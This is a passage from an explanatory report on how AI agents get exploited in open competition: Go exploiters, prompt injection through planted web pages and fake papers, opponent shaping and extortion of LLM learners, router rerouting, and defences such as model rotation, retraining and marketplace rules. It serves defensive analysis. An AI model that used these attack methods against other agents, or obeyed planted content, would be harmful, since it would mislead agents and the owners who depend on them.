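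The victim's goal is also less exact in open competition than in a game. KataGo has a fixed rule for who has won, and an opponent can't persuade it that the rule is different. The learner in Trust-and-Split did persuade GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock. An agent told to find "a good laptop" has to decide what that means, and a seller can offer a definition that suits its own stock. The exploiter doesn't have this problem, because its goal is money, which it can count exactly.

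### Attacks through what the victim reads

KataGo's exploiters could influence it only by placing stones. A deployed agent also reads web pages, emails and search results that other people wrote, so an exploiter can influence it without negotiating with it. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests agents on copies of six services, including Amazon, Gmail and the freelance site Upwork, chosen because strangers can write in many places there, such as reviews, comments and profiles. SecurityWeek reports that attackers can tailor planted content to a particular agent's abilities, such as how readily it follows instructions.

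*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) tested research agents by planting fake papers in the results they saw, with references that led to more fake papers. GPT-4o followed the trail in 93% of runs, Qwen2.5 in 96%, DeepSeek-V3 in 75% and Claude 3.5 in 24%. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Llama 3 seemed the safest at 5.6%, but it used no tools in 43% of runs and only searched in another 49%. In the 8% of runs where it did the task properly, it followed the trail 67% of the time. An agent can therefore look robust because it does very little, so its owner should measure completed work as well as resistance to attack.

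Exploiters in open competition also need a lower success rate than they do in Go. An agent that beat KataGo in 0.5% of games would have counted as a failure, but a planted review or deceptive listing that fools 0.5% of its readers can be profitable.

### Is a victim that keeps learning safer?

A victim is easier to exploit once it stops learning. If it keeps learning, it is safer against an opponent that repeats one trick. For example, a seller agent that drops its price whenever a buyer mentions a rival offer could learn from its losses and stop. But an opponent that knows how the victim learns can plan for those changes.

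Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews what economists and computer scientists have proved about this. Many learning algorithms guarantee vanishing regret, which means that over a long period they do about as well on average as the best single action would have done. One common kind chooses actions more often the more they would have earned so far. Hartline works through a game in which an opponent can exploit such a learner. In each cell below, the opponent's payoff comes first and the learner's second:

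| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent plays Up for 100 rounds, and the learner settles on Left. By then Left has earned 10 in total, while Middle would have earned −100 and Right 0. The opponent then switches to Down. Left now loses 1 a round, so after ten rounds its total has fallen to 0 and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its total is still −90, so it needs another 90 rounds to catch up. The opponent earns 2 in each of those rounds, which brings its total over all 200 rounds to 180. It could have earned no more than 0 by committing to a fixed mixture of Up and Down and letting the learner find its best reply.

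The learner's total is also 0, and no single action would have earned more over the 200 rounds, so it meets its own standard. A stricter standard, called swap regret, compares its total with what it would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Replacing Right with Middle would have earned it 90 more. An algorithm that meets the stricter standard keeps separate scores for the rounds in which it played each action, so its scores would show soon after it moved to Right that Middle was better.

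*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent of a learning algorithm with low swap regret can earn no more per round, in the long run, than it could by committing to a fixed strategy. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if the algorithm's swap regret isn't low, there is some game in which an opponent can earn significantly more.

The guarantee still allows a very bad deal, because an opponent can profit by committing to a fixed strategy. Suppose a seller with a cost of $60 never accepts less than $99 from a buyer who would pay up to $100. A buyer that learns perfectly will pay $99, since a gain of $1 is better than nothing. Hartline also notes that the guarantee needs stronger conditions when players have private information, such as hagglers' hidden limits. In one result he reviews, a seller takes the whole surplus from a buyer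 whose algorithm learns in the exploitable way, which is more than any fixed price would earn.

### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping means choosing moves for their effect on how another agent learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested it with two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. The copies played simple games in which each move was a single letter.

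The ordinary learner updated its policy after every 20-round episode to earn more points. The other agent, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and kept a running count of the outcomes across all five. Its reward therefore included what it earned after the learner had changed its behaviour. The researchers ran each shaping experiment five times, and the table shows average points per round after training:

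| Game | Payoffs | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate: 3 each. Both defect: 1 each. One defects: 4 for the defector, 0 for the other | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | Same choice: the shaper wins 1 from the learner. Different choices: the reverse | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | Both swerve: 2 each. Both go straight: −5 each. One goes straight: 3 for that player, 1 for the other | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

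The prisoner's dilemma result is worse for the learner than ordinary extortion would be. Suppose an extorter cooperates half the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates then averages 1.5, and the extorter averages 3.5. A partner that always defects averages 1 in the long run, so it does better by cooperating. This arrangement can't earn the extorter more than about 3.67, because beyond that point the partner would do better by defecting. The shaper earned 3.96, so the learner kept cooperating when it would have done better by defecting. It would have earned at least 1 by defecting in every round.

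The shaper sharply reduced its own cooperation, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. In chicken, it went straight so often early in training that the learner settled on swerving. The extra information alone did not explain the results. When the researchers gave an ordinary learner a count of past outcomes within each episode, that learner gained nothing in the first two games, and its results in chicken depended on how its opponent happened to play at the start.

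Garcia Segura and colleagues acknowledge that they used one small model, one-letter moves and games with two choices. The learner also got all its experience from the shaper. An agent retrained on conversations with thousands of customers would be much harder for any one customer to steer, unless an attacker controlled many of the accounts. Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, where two players do best by coordinating, pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points each, while a shaper and a learner averaged 3.96 each.

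A model with frozen weights can be shaped too, because it adapts to what happens during a conversation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. One agent practised against many fixed strategies until it could work out its opponent's strategy and adjust to it during the game. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort the frozen agent by exploiting its tendency to adapt. When two extorters trained against each other, both became more cooperative. A deployed agent that remembers past conversations may be extorted in the same way, even if its developer never retrains it.

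Retraining doesn't automatically make an agent safer. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made language models more exploitable in most of the model and game combinations it tested. In an auction, fine-tuning raised a Qwen model's exploitability score from 0.042 to 0.250. Further training against a range of opponents lowered it to 0.125, still above the original score.

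### Do the Go results carry over?

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It plays far above human level, and Go rewards players for withstanding an opponent. If even KataGo had a serious flaw, they argue, many other systems probably do too. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the results could have broad implications, including for large language models. A follow-up, *Beyond the Board* (Wang and Gleave, 2024), reports that three defences for Go programs stopped known exploiters but not new ones.

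*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* acknowledges that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their neural networks process the board in small patches, which may make it hard to follow a long loop of stones. Networks with larger patches did no better, but the test was not a clean comparison. If the network design is to blame, we can infer little about language models from the loop trap.

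People also disagree about how strong KataGo was in the first place. Its creator, David Wu, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that such programs are not superhuman at all, since strong human players can beat them. On that view, the attack mainly shows that people had overrated KataGo by testing it only against opponents who played normally. An owner who judges an agent by its results with ordinary customers could overrate it in the same way.

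Evidence from language models partly supports the view that lessons from games carry over to open competition. A capable model can have a flaw that a much weaker one learns to exploit, as happened with GPT-OSS-120B. Win rates as high as those against KataGo are rarer. But many of the attackers, such as the buyers with strange sales tactics, had not trained against their victims, which may partly explain their low win rates.

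### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | In the Go attacks | In deployment | Who gains from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice is cheap and private | True | Encounters cost money and leave records, unless the attacker has a copy | Usually the victim |
| The victim has to keep playing | True | It can refuse, check a claim or ask a person | The victim, where refusing is cheap |
| Failed attacks go unpunished | True | Accounts, deposits and courts are at risk, but new names are easy to get | The victim, if it can identify the attacker |
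| One side's gain is the other's loss | True | Many deals profit both sides | The victim, if dealings repeat and it punishes greed |
| The victim never changes | True during training | Owners repair flaws, and agents adapt to their opponents | The victim against a fixed trick, the exploiter if it can shape the learning |
| The exploiter can only make legal moves | True | It can write anything and plant text where the victim will read it | The exploiter |
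| Rules and goals are exact | True | Users give vague instructions | The exploiter |
| The exploiter needs a high success rate | True | It can reach many victims, so a low rate may pay | The exploiter |

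## Do randomization and model rotation protect a deployed agent?

Randomization and model rotation partly protect a deployed agent, because an exploiter needs a victim that behaves predictably. Under randomization, the agent chooses by chance among several ways of acting. Under model rotation, the model behind the agent changes from one encounter to the next. Both methods make an exploit less likely to meet the flaw it was built for, but they don't repair the flaw. They help little if the models share weaknesses or the attacker has practised against the whole mixture.

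### How a mixture limits the attacker

A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero. The owner of a deployed agent can rarely reach zero, but can use the same reasoning to choose how often to run each model. Suppose an owner can run model A or model B, and an attacker has an exploit for each. The first exploit works 90% of the time on A and 10% on B. The second works 10% of the time on A and 50% on B. The attacker knows how often the owner uses each model, but not which one it will face next.

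| Share of encounters on model A | First exploit succeeds | Second exploit succeeds | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 33.3% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The best choice is to use A a third of the time. If x is A's share, it comes from setting the two success rates equal:

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1x + 0.5(1 − x)

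At that point the attacker gains nothing by switching exploits. This is a minimax strategy, because it minimises the most that an opponent can gain. Adding A helps even though A alone is much weaker than B. But an equal split is no better than always using B, so the odds of using each model matter as much as having both.

The 36.7% cap applies only to these two exploits. If the attacker found a third that worked 60% of the time on both models, it would also work 60% of the time on any mixture of them.

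### What rotation is worth

A simple formula covers the case in which an owner uses n models equally often. Let p be the exploit's success rate on the model it was built for. Let t be the transfer fraction, so that the exploit succeeds at rate p × t on each of the other models. The attacker meets the targeted model in 1/n of encounters and another model in the rest, so the exploit succeeds at the rate

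p × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × t]

For an exploit with p = 90%, the formula gives:

| Models in rotation | No transfer (t = 0) | t = 0.2 | t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 45% | 54% | 72% |
| 4 | 22.5% | 36% | 63% |
| 10 | 9% | 25% | 58% |

The rate never falls below p × t, no matter how many models the owner adds. In the last column, that limit is 54%, and most of the reduction comes from the first few models.

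Whether the reduction stops an attacker depends on the exploit's profit per encounter. At the prices assumed earlier ($2 gained per success, five cents per encounter and $10,000 to build the exploiter), an exploit that succeeds 90% of the time pays for itself after about 5,700 encounters. Rotating among four models raises that to 25,000 if the exploit works on only one of them, so the attack takes longer to pay off but is still profitable. An exploit that succeeds only 6% of the time makes seven cents per encounter against a single model. Against the four-model rotation, it succeeds 1.5% of the time and loses two cents per encounter, so the attack is no longer profitable.

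Rotation is much weaker if the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, for instance to steal a password. If the model is drawn again for each encounter, an exploit that works in 22.5% of encounters has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The owner could instead assign each customer one randomly drawn model permanently. If exploits don't transfer between models, three-quarters of attackers then never face the model they prepared for, but an attacker who can easily open new accounts gets a new draw with each one.

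### When the formula stops working

The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell which model it faces. An attacker that can tell will use the matching exploit, and its success rate will return to that exploit's rate against its intended model. An attacker could identify a model by its behavior. When Foster asked models to choose one of two letters with equal probability, without a random-number tool, GPT-6 Luna picked the first letter named in the instruction 84% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 51%. Ten such questions would often be enough to tell the two apart.

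An attacker may not need to identify the model, because a web page has room for several planted instructions, each written for a different model. If the instructions don't interfere with one another, the attack works on whichever of those models reads the page.

The choice of model also has to be independent of anything the other side writes. Many agents already use several models, but a program called a router often chooses between them, sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong one. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) shows that adding text to a request can change where the router sends it. A filter for improbable text did not reliably catch the additions, and checking each request with another language model would add to the cost. An attacker could use such additions to reach the model it knows how to exploit. Using several models through a router therefore doesn't protect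 an agent the way choosing among them at random does.

Model rotation also depends on exploits transferring poorly between models, and measured transfer varies widely. The recorded attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed worked 67% of the time on their original target and 12% on the other two models, so rotating among the three would have cut the rate to about 30%. Rotation would help less against an exploit developed on the most robust model, since such exploits tend to transfer well.

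The formula assumes that the exploiter trained against one model. A mixture with fixed odds is also a frozen victim, so an exploiter can train against it with the same methods, although this takes more encounters because each result is noisier.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport can't cover every road and terminal at once, and anyone planning an attack can watch the patrols first. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes software that has used mixed strategies to draw up random schedules there since August 2007, first for checkpoints on the roads into the airport and later for dog teams in the terminals. Before that, the police alternated their checkpoints, so an observer could predict that one active today would be inactive tomorrow. A company that rotates its models in a fixed order is predictable in the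 same way.

ARMOR treats the problem as a game in which the police commit to a set of probabilities and the attacker, knowing them, chooses the best target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) calls this the usual assumption in such work but notes legitimate concerns about whether it always fits. It is also a cautious assumption for an agent's owner, since probabilities chosen this way can become public without harm as long as each random choice stays secret.

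The odds also depend on how much each target is worth. In an example from Pita and colleagues, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and the third road matters much less than the others. The software might cover the first two roads together 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. Each important road then has a checkpoint 85% of the time, and the minor road has one 30% of the time. Choosing pairs with equal probability would cover each road 67% of the time.

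In the researchers' calculations, three dog teams on a weighted schedule did better than six teams assigned with equal probability, with police scores of 1.37 and −1.47 respectively on one Friday. The scores use the same estimates of each target's value that the ARMOR software uses to choose its schedule, so they don't show what would happen against real attackers. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment.

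*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the airport police kept using ARMOR for ten years and seized significantly more guns and drugs after its introduction. Attacks on airports are too rare to measure directly, but fare dodging on the Los Angeles metro is common enough to allow a better test. Over 21 days in 2013, patrols planned with a similar method caught significantly more fare dodgers than the usual patrols. An earlier version had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, so the researchers built those interruptions into the plan. The comparison tested the whole planning method, so it can't show how much of the gain came from randomness alone.

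### Hiding large trades

Investment funds use randomness to hide their upcoming trades. A fund that wants to buy a million dollars' worth of shares usually splits the order into many small ones to avoid pushing up the price. If the pieces follow a pattern, a faster trader can detect it and trade ahead of the fund, as a sandwich bot does. *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (Hirschey, 2021) found that fast traders' purchases and sales tend to come before those of other investors. The effect is stronger when other investors find it harder to disguise their orders.

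Sağlam (2020), in *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, studied more than 20,000 large orders from 2011 and early 2012, averaging about $1 million each, and measured how regular the pieces of each order were in size and timing. The median order cost 2.7 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), or $270 on $1 million. Orders that were one standard deviation more predictable by one of his measures cost another 1.6 to 1.8 basis points, or $160 to $180. Predictable orders may differ from others in ways that he couldn't control for. But the link between predictability and cost weakened after a change in US rules made it harder for fast traders to anticipate orders, which supports his explanation that their anticipation raises the cost.

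A simple remedy, described in *Effective Trade Execution* (2012), is to vary the size of the pieces at random instead of selling, say, 1,000 shares each time. Xu and Cheng (2024), in *Trading Large Orders in the Presence of Multiple High-Frequency Anticipatory Traders*, go further. In their mathematical model, an informed trader buys in two stages, and fast traders get an imprecise signal of the first order and use it to predict the second. The first order is

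first order = a × (true value − current price) + z

where a is how strongly the trader acts on its information and z is random noise that it adds on purpose. The noise makes the first order larger or smaller than the information alone would justify, but it also makes the second harder to predict. Xu and Cheng conclude that the trader should add noise whenever it faces more than three fast traders. With three or fewer, it can sometimes do without, if all of them plan to sell back to the trader.

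Randomness protects these traders because they need to hide their next move. It would not have protected Timber Hill, whose program overreacted to small trades. Suppose the program in the earlier example had moved its prices by either 0 or 2 kroner, with equal probability, instead of always moving them by 1. The average movement would be the same, and the traders exploiting the program would still have made an average profit of 3,020 kroner. Randomizing a bad rule around the same average only makes the exploiter's income less steady.

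### Classifiers that choose at random

Randomized defences have been tested against attacks for longest in image classification. An attacker changes an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and a defender can add randomness to make the right change harder to find. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tests a defence that adds random noise to each feature of an image and then simplifies the image. The defence worked against attackers with little or partial knowledge of the system, but not against one that knew all the classifier's parameters and exactly how the defence worked.

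Such an attacker can use a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of finding the change that fools one version of the classifier, it tries a change against many random draws, averages the results and adjusts the change to improve the average. Against n models used equally often, it looks for the input x that maximises

(1/n) × [s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x)]

where sᵢ(x) is the chance that x fools model i. By 2018 researchers had used the method to break many randomized defences for image classifiers.

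The same approach could beat model rotation. In the table above, an exploit built for one of four models succeeds 63% of the time against the rotation if t is 0.6. An attacker who trained against all four might find an exploit that works 70% of the time on each. It would do worse against the original target but better against the rotation.

Randomization can still help a defender. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot et al., 2020) starts with one classifier, builds a second that does as well as possible against the best attack on the first, and chooses between the two at random. The paper proves that this mixture does better than the first classifier alone, even when the attacker chooses its best response to the mixture. The proof applies when the attacker's penalty grows with the size of its change to the input and the first classifier makes at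 least half of the decisions.

The theorem proves only that a mixture can be better, so a mixture may still be unsafe. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) extends the result to other kinds of randomized classifier and notes that most earlier defences gave only limited protection against more sophisticated attacks. An attacker on a commercial agent usually has less information than the strongest attackers in these studies, which helps the defender unless the rotation uses open models.

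### Mixing language models

Recent work on language models randomizes the text around a model, or combines several answers, more often than it rotates the model itself. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a defence that changes how the agent's prompt is assembled each time. An agent's software typically marks where the owner's instructions end and outside text begins. An attacker who knows the markers can fake the end of the outside text and write new instructions after it. Random markers make this hard, and the paper reports that the defence stopped more than 98% of injection attacks on several models.

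Other defences against prompt injection had equally good reported results, but did worse when Nasr and colleagues attacked each one with methods tailored to it. Random markers also don't protect against a lie that needs no fake instructions, such as a false claim about a used car.

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) comes closer to rotation. It protects detectors that look for falsified measurements in a power grid. The defender replaces a single detector with a pool of different ones and periodically renews the pool, so what an attacker has learned by probing goes out of date. Small detectors take little compute to retrain, but a company that rents its language models has to wait for its suppliers to release new ones.

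Other defences compare several answers before the agent acts. *SecInfer* (2025) has one model produce several responses under different instructions, then combines them based on the user's original request. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a jailbreak defence in which several language models answer and the system selects the response that is both helpful and harmless.

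Combining models' answers can protect an agent better or worse than rotation, depending on how well an exploit transfers between models. The next table shows results for three models and an exploit that works 90% of the time on one of them, assuming its results on the three models are otherwise independent.

| Transfer fraction | One model chosen at random | Majority vote of three | All three must agree |
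|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 30% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 66% | 74% | 26% |

When transfer is low, a majority vote stops most of the attacks. When transfer is high, it does worse than choosing a model at random, because the exploit fools each of the other models more than half the time and they outvote the one that resists. Requiring all three models to agree is safest in every row, but it triples the cost of running the agent and blocks more honest deals. If each model independently rejects 5% of good deals, this rule rejects 14% of them. An owner could reserve it for large payments and use a single random model for the rest.

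### Weaker models lower the average

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is a well-known mixture of agents. DeepMind trained a league of agents, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. In its first matches against professional players, AlphaStar used a different agent from the league in each game. It won those matches, but they weren't designed to measure how much the variety helped.

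All the agents in those matches were strong enough to beat professionals. The models an ordinary company can rent may differ much more in skill at a particular job. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models, chosen in February 2026, play 900,000 hands of two-player poker. GPT-5.2 won the most, at 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a fixed opening bet), and GPT-5 mini lost the most, at 94.9. An owner who used each for half the hands would have lost about 24 on average against that field. Rotating among the best three would have won about 34, a quarter less than using GPT-5.2 alone.

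GPT-5.2 also had a winning record against every opponent, so its owner had no reason to mix it with other models against that field. However, none of those opponents had trained specifically to beat it, which is the threat that rotation is meant to counter.

An owner also has to test candidate models on the actual job. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess but lost money at poker. Newer versions have since replaced the models tested, but rankings will probably still vary by task.

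Rotation is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough to justify the lost quality. Suppose the best model earns $10 from each honest customer, three others earn $9, and each successful exploit costs the owner $50. Rotating among all four models then costs 75 cents per honest encounter. If exploits work 90% of the time on the model they target and never on the others, rotation saves $33.75 per attack and pays for itself when attackers make up more than about 2.2% of encounters. If exploits work 60% as often on the other models (a transfer fraction of 0.6), rotation saves only $13.50 per attack, and the threshold rises to about 5.3%.

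### The randomness should come from outside the model

Foster's experiments suggest that an owner can't replace rotation by telling one model to vary its own behaviour. He gave six models a choice between two letters and told them what probability to give each. When he asked them to reason first and gave them no random-number tool, they nearly always chose the more likely letter. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so every time, even when the less likely letter should have come up in a third of the answers.

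Showing the models their own past choices didn't help. When asked to give each letter half the time over ten decisions, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99% of the time, compared with about 50% for a fair coin. All 48 sequences from Gemma 4, an open model from Google, had exactly five of each letter, a split that a fair coin would produce in about 12 of 48. The overall proportions look right, but an opponent that has seen the last choice can usually predict the next one.

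With a random-number tool, the models' average error across nine target probabilities fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. A perfect randomizer would have about the same error in samples of that size.

The tool helped much less when the models had to decide whether to randomize. In Foster's matching game, the equilibrium required players to randomize at every prize level. Gemini 3.8 Flash used the tool in every decision when one player's top prize was low, but in only 38% of decisions when that prize was highest. Gemma 4's use fell from 98% at the lowest prize to 7% at the two higher ones. In replies written without the tool, models often calculated the correct mixture and then argued for a single choice. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it should be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

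The software around the model, rather than the model itself, should make random choices. If a seller agent should refuse a discount 40% of the time, for example, the program can draw a random number for each request and tell the model whether to refuse. The same program can choose which model answers. Foster also suggests auditing the agent before deployment to see how often it makes each choice, which would show whether the frequencies match the intended odds.

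People can also undermine randomization by overriding it too often. ARMOR lets police officers force or forbid a checkpoint, because they may have information that the software lacks. Frequent overrides can undo the calculated odds, so the software warns officers when they force a checkpoint it would rarely choose or forbid one it would usually choose. A company whose staff keep switching back to their favourite model after a bad day has the same problem, and a similar warning would help.

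## What do retraining and marketplace rules add?

Rotating models makes each flaw harder to exploit, while retraining tries to remove it. A marketplace can limit the losses from a flaw without fixing it, for example by holding a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In the game of Go, retraining has worked well against attacks the defenders already knew but badly against new ones.

### Three defences for Go programs

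In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues examined three defences. For each one, they used the method that had first beaten KataGo to train new exploiters against the defended program.

One was the retraining that KataGo's own developers had begun in December 2022, using positions that contain the loop trap.

As another defence, Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round arms race. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest exploiter, then trained the exploiter against the updated KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the exploiter and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

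For the remaining defence, the researchers trained a new Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They did this in case KataGo was vulnerable to the loop trap because its network processes the board patch by patch.

New exploiters beat all three. The last column includes the training of any earlier exploiter that the new one grew out of.

| Defended program | New exploit | Victim's search, steps per move | Exploiter's win rate | Exploiter's compute as a share of the victim's |
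|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long, thin loop | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is misleading because the researchers trained the transformer for only 563 GPU-days. They adapted the original exploiter to it with about 409 more GPU-days.

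Most of the new exploits were loops of a different shape or size. They would be no harder for a person to handle than the original, since capturing the small group inside the loop in time defeats them all. The gift exploit was a new kind of attack. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to take one back, but the rules forbid any move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board, and the exploiter has arranged the game so that the recapture would repeat one. One of the exploiter's dead groups then comes back to life. This happened even though KataGo had trained under the rule and its network receives a marker on every move the rule forbids.

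Retraining made KataGo harder to attack. The long-loop exploiter won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. But retraining also made KataGo a weaker player. With equal search, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the version that had gone through nine rounds of retraining.

Compute requirements also favoured the attacker. In the nine-round arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, but an attacker who already has an exploiter can often adapt it. The exploiter that beat the May 2024 KataGo was adapted from one that Wang and colleagues had trained against an earlier version. The extra training took about 293 GPU-days, or about $7,000 at the $1 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, while the victim's training had used more than 41,000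 GPU-days.

Later work has reduced the flaw by redesigning the network. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated KataGo-style layers with transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, the attack's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%, and the mixed network also played better Go than an ordinary one with the same number of layers. However, those games test resistance to a known attack, and the defended versions of KataGo had also passed that kind of test.

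### Fresh attackers make the fairer test

The same problem affects tests of other agents. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained RL agents with six defences and tested each against one attack at 432 different settings. The strongest 5% of settings against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. A developer who reuses an attack tuned to someone else's defence will therefore overestimate how well their own defence works.

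*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an arms race for language models in which an attacker learns to write prompt injections. Attackers trained against a single fixed defender did better against that defender but worse against others, and they tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, pushed the attacker to look for each model's own weaknesses. The Go defences lacked this variety, since almost every attack in KataGo's retraining was a loop.

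### Teaching an agent to reciprocate

Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues adapted for language models, trains an agent so that an opponent earns less by being greedy than by cooperating. The method doesn't involve listing possible attacks.

The method relies on a quantity called the advantage, which is how much better a move turned out for a player than average. Ordinary RL makes a move more likely when the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a term, so that, leaving aside a discount on later rounds,

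weight on a move = own advantage + β × past × other player's advantage

Here "past" is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most, and β sets how much the extra term matters. Suppose β is 0.1. The agent can give up coins that the other player values more, or it can claim everything:

| Move | Own advantage | Other player's advantage | Weight after good rounds (past = +15) | Weight after bad rounds (past = −15) |
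|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the coins | −2 | +4 | +4 | −8 |
| Claim everything | +2 | −4 | −4 | +8 |

Training makes moves with positive weights more likely, so the agent learns to be generous to partners who have treated it well and greedy towards those who haven't. This is why a learner trained against a frozen agent of this kind ended up cooperating, whereas its counterpart exploited GPT-OSS-120B.

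The researchers also kept a store of past versions of the agent and drew some of its training opponents from it, because an agent that only plays its latest self can forget how to deal with older styles of play. The store helped most in a game where two players divide several kinds of item without talking. Agents there averaged 111 points a round with the store and 83 without it, and 83 is about what two greedy agents earn. In Trust-and-Split, removing the store made no clear difference. The store did not help without the extra term, since every run without that term ended in greed.

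Advantage Alignment works only where cooperation can pay both sides. In a zero-sum game, the other player's advantage is always the exact opposite of the agent's own, so the formula reduces to

weight on a move = own advantage × (1 − β × past)

The extra term now carries no information about reciprocity. With β at 0.1 and a past of +15, the bracket is −0.5, so training would reinforce the agent's losing moves. The method could not have helped KataGo, and it offers little to sandwich bots or bot detectors, whose opponents gain only at their expense.

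The method is unreliable even in suitable games. Three training runs on Olmo 3, a different language model, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Simply instructing a model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two games about dividing goods. Piche and colleagues also note that they tested robustness by experiment and have no worst-case guarantee. The Go results suggest that more varied exploiters might still find a weakness.

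### Rules that cap the loss

A marketplace or a payment system can enforce a rule whatever the agent has been persuaded to do. Such rules leave the agent as exploitable as before and limit what an exploit can take. Each has a cost, which often falls on someone other than the cheat:

| Rule | What a cheat can still do | Who pays for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hard price limit | Take nearly all the profit inside the limit | The agent's owner, when the limit blocks a good deal |
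| Cap on total spending | Take everything up to the cap | The agent's owner, when the agent runs out of budget |
| Checked identity or deposit | Cheat until someone reports it | Honest newcomers, who must prove themselves or tie up money |
| Escrow | Deliver poor goods that pass inspection | Honest sellers, who wait for their money, and whoever pays the inspector |
| Mediation | Offer a bad price and hope the victim accepts | The marketplace that runs the mediator |

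In the coffee-bean game, software that rejected any price below $4 would have prevented every loss the researchers counted, but it would not have stopped tricks that only reduce the seller's profit.

Identity checks work best when a new identity is expensive. The signatures some bots now use are little help if an operator can sign under many names, but a marketplace can require a deposit for each name. In Agent Bazaar's used-car market, each fraudulent sale could bring in $22,500 more than the car was worth. If a seller could make three such sales under one name, the deposit would have to exceed $67,500 to remove the profit, and every honest newcomer would have to put up the same amount.

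### A mediator in a market with cheats

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight sets of rules in a simulated barter market. Its 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each needed unit it consumed. It could accept a trade, refuse it, or take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. The agents could send messages and were instructed to care only about their own points.

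After round 50, the researchers added four scripted agents that always cheated. They added four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. The table gives the average points earned by honest agents.

| Rule added to free communication | Rounds 1–50, no scripted cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
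| A regulator fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
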